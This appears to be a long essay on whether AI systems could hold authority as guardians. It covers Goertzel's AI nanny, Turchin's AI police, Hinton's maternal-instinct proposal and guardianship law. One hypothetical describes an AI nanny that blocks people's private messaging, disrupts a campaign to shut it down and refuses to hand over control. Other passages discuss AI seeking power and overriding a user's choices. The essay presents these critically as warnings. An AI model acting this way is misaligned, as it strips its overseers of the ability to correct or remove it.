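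Viehoff admits that the argument depends on how much people currently disagree. If an AI system persuaded everyone to adopt its moral views, they might all recognise it as the expert, but their agreement would then be poor evidence of its wisdom. Agreement is also unnecessary when the system governs only one person, who just has to be able to tell that it is reliable.

The argument has an awkward result for people with severe dementia, who may be unable to recognise a good adviser. If they cannot, expertise would not directly give anyone authority over them, although they plainly need help. The comparison with parents suggests a solution, since a court or other outside body can choose a guardian and monitor what the guardian does.

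Viehoff also allows expertise to count in choosing who holds an office, as long as the office's authority rests on something else. Voters may prefer the more competent candidate, but the winner's authority comes from the office. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that well-designed elections are a way to get rule by an especially competent group without the usual objections to rule by the wise. People could in principle appoint an AI system to such an office. But Viehoff warns constitution-writers against fixing the qualifications for office far into the future, because the problems a country faces will change and so will the virtues it needs. Permanently appointing an AI system would carry the same risk, which is much smaller when voters choose someone for four years.

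### Telling someone what to do

The philosopher Stephen Darwall attacks Raz's theory with an example similar to the case of the retired man's assistant. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) explains that Darwall imagines a financial expert whose instructions would make him much better at saving for retirement, and supposes that he has no strong reason to decide for himself. Raz's conditions seem to hold, yet the expert can only advise Darwall. If he ignored her, he would be imprudent, but he would not violate any right of hers to be obeyed.

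Raz agreed that the expert had no authority to give orders, but denied that this refuted his theory. Once she has named the best pension fund, Darwall can believe her and then knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so a command would add nothing. She is also an expert only on which fund he should pick *if* he is going to invest in one. To tell him that he must invest at all, she would need to know far more about his life.

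On Raz's account, real authority is easier to find where an instruction creates a new reason, as when a legislator decides which side of the road people must drive on. An AI system that directed traffic out of a burning city might have such authority, because drivers would be safer if they all followed one plan. In the loan case, Raz's reply supports only conditional advice from the assistant, something like "if you want to be sure of keeping the money, don't send it".

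Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, argues that facts about which outcomes would be good can never by themselves give someone the standing to make demands of others. He asks the reader to imagine that a man is standing on their foot. They could get the man to see that it hurts, which gives him the same reason to move that anyone would have to relieve pain. Or they could demand that he move, which presupposes that they have the standing to demand it and that he is answerable to them. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) therefore objects that Raz gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. On Darwall's view, anyone who claims authority must be able to justify it to the people under it, as equals who can hold themselves responsible.

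No increase in intelligence would answer Darwall's objection. A system that predicted every consequence of the loan would still lack the standing to forbid it. But in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas start from a thinner idea, that practical authority is normative authority over action rather than belief. Someone who starts there may see no need for a separate kind of standing. Darwall's account also fits ordinary adults better than toddlers, who cannot yet hold themselves responsible and still need somebody to decide for them.

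### A guardian that really is wise and good

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known case against rule by guardians. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, gives one chapter to the idea and another to criticising it. In an earlier book on who should control nuclear weapons, Dahl had described what guardians would need: moral knowledge of the public good, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue it. His main objections are that

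- moral and technical knowledge are different, so an expert on missiles has no special insight into how many deaths a country should risk to deter a war;
- people generally know their own interests better than anyone else does; and
- citizens could not trust guardians to stay virtuous, or remove them if they did not.

These are strong objections to generals and scientists. Suppose, though, that an AI system really had both kinds of knowledge and really was benevolent.

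If the system had both moral and technical knowledge, the difference between the two would not be an objection to the system itself. It would still matter to everyone else, who would see an excellent technical record and have to decide whether the system's moral judgement was equally good. Viehoff describes this difficulty.

The point about interests would still partly hold. After years of managing the retired man's affairs, the system might predict his regrets better than he could. But some of what is good for him depends on decisions he has not made yet. If he is torn between his savings and his friend's shop, there may be no answer for the system to find until he decides which matters more to him.

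If the system were benevolent, the objection about trust would change most. The system would not abuse its power while it stayed benevolent, but its developers might retrain or replace it, and people could not observe its benevolence directly. They would still need a way to remove it. A benevolent system could accept being removable, unless it was so confident in itself that it saw removal only as a mistake people might make, as in the off-switch game.

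In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) rejects Dahl's arguments, including the claims that an elite might not act on moral truth unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, which casts doubt on the moral case for universal suffrage. This supports the premise that some people know better, which Estlund never denied. He makes an exception when someone's competence is low enough, but otherwise the premise does not show that those who know better should rule.

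### Advising, refusing, preventing and overriding

An assistant that knows better can use its knowledge in several ways, most of which don't require authority over anyone. It can give advice, such as warning the retired man that he will probably lose the $60,000, as long as it is honest and has something worth saying.

When an assistant refuses to help, it is deciding about its own conduct. A human accountant may decline to arrange a loan that looks ruinous, and the client can go elsewhere. The assistant may have less freedom to refuse, because the man gave it access to his account on the understanding that it would move money when told to. If it won't, it should tell him immediately so that he can go to the bank. If it controls the only way to move the money, refusing has the same effect as blocking the loan and needs the same justification.

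The justification for preventing harm to third parties rests on their claims. If $30,000 of the money belonged to the man's sister, the assistant could have grounds to hold back her half without judging his competence. Caplan used a similar argument in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006). When economists stop voters from imposing a tariff, he wrote, they are mostly stopping the majority from bossing consumers around. But Estlund noted in *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that Caplan also seemed willing to overrule voters when they harmed only themselves.

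An AI system could make the same slide, because almost every choice affects somebody. If the friend defaults, the man's daughter will inherit less. But the money is his, so a smaller inheritance does not wrong her, and her disappointment is not a reason for the assistant to stop him. Even a real threat to someone else justifies stopping only the threatening act.

When the assistant overrides the man, it replaces a decision he has made about his own affairs. It needs authority for this from a source other than its forecast, such as a court appointment or the man's own consent. He would have given that consent if, for example, he had requested a payment hold in advance.

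## Proposals to build a machine guardian for humanity

The retired man gives his assistant a small, well-defined authority over him when he asks in advance for a hold on large payments. Some AI researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for all of humanity, in which a machine would protect everyone and have powers that nobody could easily take back. Ben Goertzel suggested a temporary nanny in 2011. Since August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Humans install the guardian in both proposals, but it could gain powers that they never meant to give it.

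### Goertzel's AI nanny

An AI nanny is a proposed AI system with power over the whole world, built to protect humanity from its own technology for a limited time. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, first with the technology of the day and then with that of a couple of decades later. He doubted that regulators could keep up, and he thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. He suggested that a mildly superhuman one could keep order while people worked on that problem, delaying the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows.

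The nanny would have

- intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes;
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical;
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, automated buildings and self-driving cars; and
- an explicit set of goals, and a way of choosing whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them.

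Its designers would program in these goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing its goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing;
- a duty to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
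- a strong inhibition against actions whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about the action in advance; and
- a duty to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. He dislikes bosses and admits that the idea irritates him, but he compares it to government, which he also finds both offensive and necessary. His argument has five premises:

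1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. Building an AI nanny is much easier than building a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies is undesirable.

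The first four premises are empirical, and Goertzel considers them likely but not certain. The fifth is a value judgement. A year later, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a nanny designed to hold off the Singularity forever, which the fifth premise seems to rule out.

The third premise amounts to a finding that humanity lacks the capacity to monitor dangerous technology. On the threshold view, that could at most justify handing over the monitoring, but the nanny would also take charge of disease and the supply of housing, which the premise does not mention.

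### What the nanny would decide for itself

After 200 years, the nanny would pass control to a more intelligent AI rather than return it to people. It would also strongly influence when this happened. Research on more intelligent AI could threaten the nanny, so it would have to judge which experiments to forbid and which might produce its successor.

Goertzel says that if people learned how to build a safe successor after only 20 years, they could comfortably wait the other 180, although a duty to hand over control "within" 200 years seems to allow an earlier date. If they still had not learned how after 200 years, one possibility he suggests is to launch the nanny again for another couple of hundred years. The second launch could have a more sophisticated condition for giving up control, which the nanny itself might devise.

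The rule about a strong majority is less democratic than it sounds, because the nanny predicts what people would say if they knew instead of letting them vote. Suppose that a strong majority means 75%, and that 80% of people would oppose closing every private biology laboratory. If the nanny underestimates that opposition by ten points, it closes them. Even with a perfect estimate, it could do something that 70% of people opposed, or 5.6 billion people in a world of eight billion. Designers could replace the prediction with real votes, at least for actions that the nanny could safely announce. They would still have to worry about how much a system that ran the world's information networks had shaped the answers, as in Kumar's example of the babysitter.

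Goertzel's sketch, which he calls highly simplified, does not rank the goals. If a strong majority wanted to change them, the nanny's inhibition against opposing the majority would conflict with its inhibition against changing its goals, and it would have to decide which was stronger. It would also have to decide which of its critics were intelligent and thoughtful enough to deserve an open mind. Goertzel concedes that the nanny might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded and then stick closed-mindedly to a wrong reading of everything else.

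A reader who commented on Goertzel's article made the opposite objection, asking what sort of nanny has to follow rules made by the children. If the nanny really is wiser than people, the inhibitions people write for it will sometimes stop it from doing good. Goertzel accepts this drawback by including them.

### Answers to the critics

Goertzel argues that absolute power would not necessarily corrupt the nanny, because the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology and not about intelligent systems in general. He says an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to become greedy. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such rivals.

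This reply seems too quick, because a system without greed or rivals can still have reason to seek power if power helps it reach its goals. Goertzel also gives the nanny an explicit duty to prevent threats to its own work. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) expect that military infrastructure would be useful to any first superintelligent AI, partly for stopping governments from switching it off.

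To explain how the nanny would notice someone building a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compares the nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps or "intellectually challenged" people. He offers the comparison as reassurance, though it is close to the one that Wikler found troubling.

Other critics asked how anyone could trust the builders not to add a secret command that made the nanny obey only them. Goertzel answers that builders suspected of this would risk capture and torture by people who wanted the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would make it less likely. He answers only "Oops" when asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

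Goertzel's general defence is that the nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. That standard is fair, but it should take into account whether people can correct the nanny's mistakes. His comparison with government is weak on this point, because people have often replaced bad governments.

The most damaging objection is to the fourth premise. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI. If so, anyone able to build a safe nanny could probably build the friendly AI instead.

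Goertzel thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and the nanny would mostly avoid this problem. He has a point, since a system that changes little is easier to understand. But its designers would still have to define "involuntary death" or "a strong majority would oppose" precisely enough for a system with worldwide power to act on, and get it right the first time. The inhibition against changing goals makes this harder because it would also preserve any mistakes in them.

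### Turchin's AI police

Alexey Turchin's answer to this objection is to make the guardian less intelligent and give it less to do. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of nanny:

1. a worldwide surveillance system with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI;
2. an AI that relies on a vast store of knowledge and not on flexible reasoning, built as an international project, perhaps under an "AI king", a computer copy of a human mind running at high speed;
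3. AI police, a network of narrow AI systems that prevents the appearance of self-improving AI and other dangers; and
4. Goertzel's nanny, which they regard as a form of superintelligence and as hard to control as any other.

A weaker system might be clever enough to police research and still simple enough for people to control. AI police would also act less like guardians. They would stop people from endangering others, as in the case of the laboratory director, without having to judge anyone incompetent or make anyone accept medical treatment or a new house. Their powers would still be enormous, since finding every hidden AI project would mean watching nearly everyone who owned powerful computers.

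Goertzel says little about how an AI nanny would come to power, and Turchin and colleagues treat this as the main unsolved problem. The nanny would probably need a world government, which they think is unlikely to form peacefully. Countries might give up their sovereignty after a disaster, such as a computer virus that used AI to devastate infrastructure. Otherwise somebody would have to use force. An American AI's attempt to stop a Chinese one could be an act of war, and a rival that saw someone building such a system might launch a nuclear strike to prevent it.

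A less intelligent nanny would not avoid this problem. *Narrow AI Nanny* first examines how narrow AI could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, and then how they could turn that advantage into enough control to prevent superintelligence. If the owners followed that order, most people would learn about their guardian only after the owners had gained the advantage.

Turchin and colleagues also worried in 2019 that the chance for a single international project might be lost, because many large companies had begun their own projects. Seven years later, several companies have systems of similar ability, so a nanny would have to take control from powerful rivals. Goertzel's picture of one system supervising chimps doesn't include such rivals.

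### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton believes that people will not be able to control a superintelligence. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would fail, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He thought a superintelligent AI could control people as easily as an adult can control a three-year-old by offering sweets. He therefore argued that the AI must want to look after people. His model is a mother and her baby, in which the less intelligent of the two guides the more intelligent. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said that month, according to American University's *Hinton and AI*.

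Hinton's proposal is about motives and includes none of Goertzel's specifications. Asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". He said there might be other ways to live alongside a superintelligence with its own intentions, but that he could not see one.

In 2026 Hinton returned several times to the idea of giving AI maternal instincts, and made its difficulties clearer. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September he said present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goals people give them, so they lack the motive he wants. In October, at a science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). The same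 month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*), which suggests that he does not want to rely on maternal instincts alone.

### An experiment with thirsty people

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tests part of the idea in a tiny simulated world. At first, Balogh reverses the roles, and a "mother" network raises a "child" network to care about other people. The simulated people ask for water, and the child must bring it within two steps, though it could earn more reward by working on its own task. The child learns to score every action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the person affected, including what the action leaves possible afterwards. If any action scores at least 0.5, the child may choose only among the actions that do.

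In one situation, the water is poisoned and the machine has two steps left. Handing over the water scores 0. Doing its own task hurts nobody at that moment but leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action allowed.

Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh a discount. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the child multiplied each action's reward by its score, and that replacing the water was worth 3 and its own task 10. The task would count for 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the child would replace the water. If the reward for the task rose to 100, the task would count for 20, and the child would choose it and let the person go thirsty. The veto forbids the task however large the reward. Balogh proved that this protection holds while the child keeps learning, provided that nothing tampers with the veto or with the rules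 for updating the network.

Hinton's October question was about tampering, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. The experiment also leaves out what matters most about guardians, because nobody in the experiment's world can refuse help. Clean water counts as harmless even when the recipient did not ask for it. A network could therefore get a perfect score for care without learning to accept a refusal.

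### "You can't fire your mother"

Hinton thinks a mother is a better model for AI than an assistant. People can dismiss an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him. He sees this as an advantage because, if people could not dismiss a superintelligence anyway, they would be much better off with one that was devoted to them. The argument is strong if he is right that people could not dismiss it. But the inability to dismiss a guardian is usually a reason not to appoint it, and Hinton's proposal gives up on dismissal from the start.

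Mothers also overrule babies. Hinton is right that a baby has great influence over its mother, since its crying can get her out of bed at night. But she decides what to do next, and a baby that screams at the vaccination needle still gets the injection. The example shows that a weak being can be safe with a much stronger one, which is Hinton's main point, but it gives no reason to think that the weaker one would keep any authority over its own life. Supporters could answer that adults, unlike babies, can say what they want. A caring AI would probably listen, but it could still refuse to defer to them, as Rob did with Alice's hotel.

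A mother's authority shrinks as her baby grows up, but people would not grow up relative to a superintelligence, which could go on improving while they stayed much the same. If the gap in ability is what makes them babies, they would remain babies permanently. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's related fear that AI might spoil people until they became passive. Christian regards this as a distorted kind of caregiving. Hinton could therefore reply that good mothers want their children to become independent, so developers should teach AI systems what good care involves.

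The reply is right about good mothers, but it means the proposal depends on much more than instinct. The same paper points out that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its own. An AI could care intensely about keeping people alive but very little about what they wanted to do with their lives.

Human motherhood is fairly safe partly because mothers are not the most powerful people around. A child cannot replace its mother, but relatives, teachers and doctors may notice early that something is wrong, and a judge can take the child away from her. A superintelligent mother would have no court above it. The global body that Hinton supports might be able to act as a court while AI systems were still too weak to defy it.

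A maternal instinct in machines would also need something to sustain it. Evolution favoured mothers who cared for their infants because the infants carried their genes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines what might have a similar effect on machines. If AI systems sometimes fail and need people to restore them, and people mainly restore the well-behaved ones, then treating people well helps an AI lineage survive. The effect depends on the machines continuing to need people, and even successful alignment can erode after human control ends. This poses a difficulty for Hinton's proposal, because people as helpless as babies would have nothing the machines needed.

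### Leaving humanity in charge

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) aimed to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. It proposed a superintelligent AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed, rather than on goals its programmers had chosen. Goertzel's nanny, by contrast, would follow a list of goals from its designers for up to 200 years.

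Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond guesses wrongly and picks box A, but in a sense they want box B. Giving them box B corrects a mistake about facts, as the man on the damaged bridge might want someone to do. The further the extrapolation goes, the less it resembles that case. The man who refuses a heart operation might accept it if he were wiser and braver than he is, but acting on that would override his actual decision.

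Requiring agreement gives some protection. The AI would hold back where extrapolated wishes conflicted, so it would be unlikely to impose one group's way of life on another. People might also, on reflection, want their actual refusals respected, and then the AI would respect them. But only the AI could report the result of the extrapolation, and nobody could check it by asking the wiser people it described, because they don't exist. The nanny's majority rule has the same weakness in a milder form, because the nanny would predict the views of people who know about one planned action and are otherwise unchanged.

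Goertzel rejected Yudkowsky's approach as impractical, saying that it would probably need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. If the proposals worked, Yudkowsky's would have humanity following its own considered wishes, while Goertzel's would place humanity under a new and more intelligent AI.

### From installed to self-appointed

Humans who install a guardian can limit what it does and for how long, unlike with a guardian that appoints itself. But the difference depends on who installs it. Goertzel says a nanny could come from cooperation between the most powerful governments, or from one party acting "without asking everybody else's permission". In the second case, humans would have appointed the nanny, but for nearly everyone on Earth it would be no different from one that had appointed itself.

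Even a properly appointed guardian can come to exceed its authority. In one hypothetical case, every government signs a treaty creating an AI nanny to stop anyone from building engineered viruses or unsafe AI. In its fifth year, some programmers write software that hides their messages from its surveillance. The software is harmless, but the nanny blocks it because it makes the nanny's job harder. In the thirtieth year, a political movement campaigns to shut the nanny down. The nanny calculates that a shutdown would expose billions of people to danger and predicts that no strong majority would object to its interference if they understood the risk, so it disrupts the campaign. In the two-hundredth year, it examines the AI that should replace it, concludes that the replacement is unsafe, and remains in control.

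In this story, the nanny expanded the scope of its decisions without lying or changing its goals, so an inhibition against changing them would not have stopped it. It began by preventing particular acts that endangered other people and ended by ruling on whether people were fit to judge their own safety, a power the treaty never gave it. By then, most of those living under it might have been born after the treaty, and nobody had ever asked for their consent.

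The treaty could have made this harder by listing the forbidden acts, leaving the choice of a successor to a human institution, and ending the nanny's powers on a fixed date unless people voted to renew them. Guardianship law has rules like these, but governments have often kept temporary powers despite similar limits. The end date would work only if someone could enforce it against a system that controlled the robots and the surveillance network.

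## How the law appoints, limits, reviews and removes guardians

Under guardianship law, a court decides how far a guardian's powers reach and when they should end, decisions the nanny in that story made for itself. The most detailed American model is the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a 2017 statute whose drafters dropped the word "ward". States can choose whether to enact it and may amend it. Nineteen have enacted some edition of the uniform guardianship law, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act*.

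The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a bill to adopt the Act, gives its wording and section numbers. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reprints many of the drafters' official comments, which explain what the steps are for.

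### From petition to hearing

Suppose the retired man has a serious stroke a few years after lending his friend the $60,000. He loses track of conversations, forgets his medicines and cannot work out where to live when the hospital discharges him. His daughter asks a court to make her his guardian.

Under section 302, anyone interested in his welfare may file a petition, so she can start the case but cannot decide it. She must describe what he needs, list the less restrictive alternatives she has tried or considered, and explain why they would not be enough. If she wants every power a guardian can have, she must also explain why fewer powers would not be enough. These requirements discourage people from seeking a guardian out of habit or convenience. She must also say where she expects him to live and name anyone she wants to keep away from him. The drafters wanted him and his relatives to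 learn of such plans in time to oppose them.

Section 303 requires someone to hand the person facing guardianship the petition and a notice of the hearing, in plain language and large type, at least 14 days ahead, so that the case cannot go on without his knowledge. Without this, the court cannot appoint a guardian. Under Section 114 he cannot waive notice, so a relative cannot get him to sign the right away. His close family, his carers and anyone who has regularly helped him make decisions over the past six months also receive notice, since they may know that he manages better than the petition suggests. The case can continue even if one of them never receives notice, because the drafters did not want a single missing relative to delay it.

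The judge has so far heard only the daughter's side, so under section 304 the court sends a visitor with training or experience in the kind of difficulty she has described. The visitor interviews the man in person, explains what he could lose, asks what he thinks of his daughter as guardian, sees his home and the place he might move to, and talks to his doctors. The visitor must then report which everyday tasks the man can do alone, which he could do with help and which he cannot do. A petitioner naturally concentrates on the last group. The drafters add that the daughter should not nominate the visitor, and that nobody who works for an institution where the man lives should take the job.

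Under section 305, his lawyer must argue for what he wants, as far as anyone can find that out, and otherwise for the least restrictive result consistent with his interests. Without that rule, everyone in the courtroom might pursue his welfare rather than his wishes. The Act offers states two versions of the right to a lawyer. Under Alternative A, the court appoints a lawyer if he asks for one, if the visitor recommends it or if the judge thinks he needs one. Under Alternative B, the court appoints a lawyer for anybody who doesn't have one. The drafters expected judges to appoint a lawyer in virtually every case even under Alternative A.

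Section 306 entitles him to a professional evaluation. Even if he doesn't ask for one, the judge must order it unless the judge already knows enough about his needs and abilities. The evaluator reports what he can and can't do and gives a prognosis, which matters after a stroke because he may be much better in six months. He may refuse to take part, but the judge would then have to rely more on what his daughter says.

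The hearing cannot normally take place without him. If he can't get to the courthouse, section 307 requires the judge to try to hold it somewhere he can reach or to let him attend by video. He may call witnesses and question the visitor, and under section 107 he may demand a jury. A stroke can impair speech without impairing thought, and a judge who had read only the paperwork could mistake a speech problem for a mental one.

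Under Section 301, the judge can appoint a guardian only after finding that he cannot meet essential requirements for his health, safety or self-care because he cannot handle information or decisions, even with support. The judge must also find that nothing less restrictive would meet his needs. Both findings require clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than most civil cases require but lower than the one for a criminal conviction. This guards against appointing a guardian when the evidence is closely balanced. The drafters also stopped asking judges to label people "incapacitated", so that judges would have to say what the particular person can and cannot do.

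### The order and the way out of it

Suppose the judge finds that the man cannot manage his medicines or compare care homes, but can say whom he wants to see and how he wants to spend his day. Section 301 allows the guardian only the powers that the man's limitations make necessary, so the judge gives the daughter authority over treatment and housing. Section 310 requires the order to list those powers. He keeps the rights to vote and to marry unless the judge makes separate findings for removing them. Appointing a conservator to manage his savings requires meeting another test.

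The daughter has 60 days to file a plan under section 316, including any goals for restoring his rights, and he can object to it. Under section 313, she must make the decision she believes he would make if he were able, unless it would unreasonably harm him. This rule is meant to stop her from putting her own preferences ahead of his. Under section 315, unless a court order allows more, she can keep a friend or relative away from him for no more than seven business days, and only with good cause to think that person poses a risk of significant harm.

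A guardian must report to the court every year under section 317. The report covers the condition of the person under guardianship, the guardian's visits, the money the guardian has handled, how far the person took part in decisions and whether the person still needs a guardian. The person gets a copy. The court must review each report at least once a year and decide whether the guardianship should continue, and it may send someone to interview the guardian or the person. Without this review, a guardianship could continue for decades because nobody had asked whether to end it.

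If a guardian neglects her duties, the court can replace her under section 318. The person under guardianship can start this process himself, and a letter to the judge may be enough to get a hearing. The judge may refuse a hearing if a petition in the past six months raised much the same facts. This prevents endless litigation but could leave him waiting if the first judge got it wrong.

Eighteen months after the stroke, he can follow a conversation and manage his medicines with reminders on his phone. Section 313 requires the daughter to tell the court immediately that he can exercise his rights again. If she doesn't, he or anyone interested in his welfare can ask the court to end the guardianship under section 319. Once he presents enough evidence for ending it, the judge must do so unless somebody proves that he still meets the original test. Mill also thought the burden of proof should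 fall on whoever wants to control an adult.

### One decision at a time

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats each decision separately and presumes that people have the capacity to make it unless specific grounds are met. Under section 3, people are unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. Section 2 also requires the inability to result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so people do not lack capacity merely because they are stubborn or badly informed.

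In 2015 a London hospital asked the Court of Protection, which hears cases about mental capacity, for permission to give a woman kidney dialysis she had refused. The treatment would probably have saved her life. The judge ruled that she was free to refuse it, however unwise others might think her decision, because the hospital had not shown that she was unable to weigh the choice.

English law requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the Uniform Act's. However, the court should prefer making a single decision itself to appointing a deputy, the English equivalent of a guardian, and a deputy's powers should be as limited in scope and duration as is practicable. Under section 20, deputies have no power over a decision if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person can make it. If the retired man had lived in England, a deputy would have lost power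 over his medicines once there were reasonable grounds to believe that he could manage them, whereas under the Uniform Act the daughter's power lasts until a court changes the order.

English law also comes closer than the Uniform Act to tolerating self-appointed guardians. Section 5 protects carers from liability if they take reasonable steps to check someone's capacity, reasonably believe that the person lacks it, and act in the person's best interests. A nurse can therefore wash or treat a confused patient without going to court. But this defence covers one act of care at a time and gives the nurse no continuing authority over the patient. A court can also later examine whether the nurse's belief was reasonable.

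The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, sets an international standard. Article 12(4) requires safeguards against abuse in every measure that relates to a person's legal capacity, meaning their power to hold rights and to act on them. Such measures must

- respect the person's rights, will and preferences;
- be free of conflict of interest and undue influence;
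- be proportional and tailored to the person's circumstances;
- apply for the shortest time possible; and
- be subject to regular review by a competent, independent and impartial authority or judicial body.

The more a measure affects someone's rights and interests, the stronger the safeguards must be. The Uniform Act has rules for most of these safeguards, but it sets no end date for an ordinary guardianship and relies on the annual review to end one that is no longer needed.

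### Who appoints the guardian, and who may serve

A daughter may know her father far better than the judge does, but she cannot appoint herself his guardian, however good her reasons. Even an emergency guardian needs a judge's order. The 1997 uniform act let a spouse or parent name an adult's guardian in a will or other document. The 2017 drafters removed that option because it conflicted with their commitment to due process and to less restrictive alternatives.

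Section 309 requires the judge to consider the man's own nominee for guardian before his wife or children. If several candidates have an equal claim, the judge considers their skills and whether they share the man's values. A skilled manager who thought the man's loan to his friend was foolish might be a worse choice than a less able cousin who understood it.

Conflict-of-interest rules exclude some candidates regardless of skill. An owner, operator or employee of a long-term care facility where he receives care cannot become his guardian unless they are related to him. Otherwise the facility could decide that he should stay and keep paying. Others who sell him services may serve only if they are relatives, or if clear and convincing evidence shows that they are the best qualified available and that appointing them is in his best interest. This rule would cover the company behind his bank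 assistant. The professional who evaluates him must have nothing to gain or lose from the result. Once appointed, the daughter must disclose gifts from anyone who provides him with goods or services, and any business ties to people she pays.

These rules leave an obvious gap for family members. A relative who expects to inherit a man's house loses money for every month he spends in an expensive care home, yet the Act allows her to serve as his guardian. There is a good reason for this, since excluding everyone with a stake in his estate would exclude most of the people who love him. Guardians may also take reasonable fees from the person's property with the court's approval, so a professional loses income when a client recovers. The Uniform Law Commission says that the Act limits what guardians can charge for opposing attempts to change the guardianship. Without such a limit, a man trying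 to end his guardianship could have to pay for both sides of the dispute.

### Why full guardianship remains the default

A less restrictive alternative might be a power of attorney, a pill dispenser with an alarm, or supported decision-making with helpers the person has chosen. A court can also approve a single transaction or treatment through what the Act calls a protective arrangement. If none of these is enough, the court considers a limited guardianship before a full one, which gives the guardian every power state law allows.

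American courts have long had such options. Idaho appears to have passed the first limited guardianship statute in 1976, and more than forty states had one by 1987, according to Kohn and English in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships* (2022). The idea came from mental health law, where a court had ruled in 1966 that the state should use the least restrictive alternative before confining someone. But Kohn and English find that full orders remain far more common. They collected the figures for Iowa and the District of Columbia in this table, and the Center for American Progress reports those for Virginia. Maine's figures come from a study by Disability Rights Maine, an advocacy group, described in The Maine Monitor's *In Maine's probate courts, most adults placed in guardianships don't have lawyers*.

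| Place and period | Finding |
|---|---|
| District of Columbia, 2015–17 (people with intellectual and developmental disabilities) | At least 84% of guardianships granted were full and permanent |
| Virginia, 2015–21 | An average of 96% were full |
| Maine, 2019–21 | More than 90% were full |
| Ten Iowa counties, 2014 survey | 1% of adult guardianships were limited |

These places are not a random sample of the country, but their results are consistent with an older study of public guardianship, published in 2007. *Understanding the Gap* notes that courts in that study ordered limited guardianships in under 10% of cases.

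Law professors Nina Kohn and David English say paperwork discourages limited guardianships. In most states, a petitioner can request full powers without listing them, but has to list each power in a request for limited ones. The same is true for judges when they write the order. Judges may also expect a person with a disease like Alzheimer's to need more help soon, and grant full powers now to avoid another hearing in a year. If a statute merely states a preference for limited orders, following it therefore means extra work for everyone involved, on behalf of a person who may not be able to complain.

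The Uniform Act tries to reverse this. The petitioner has to justify asking for full powers, and the judge has to make additional findings to grant them. Kohn and English call the second requirement a "speed bump". They have higher hopes for protective arrangements, because a court that approves a single operation or house sale doesn't have to monitor anybody afterwards.

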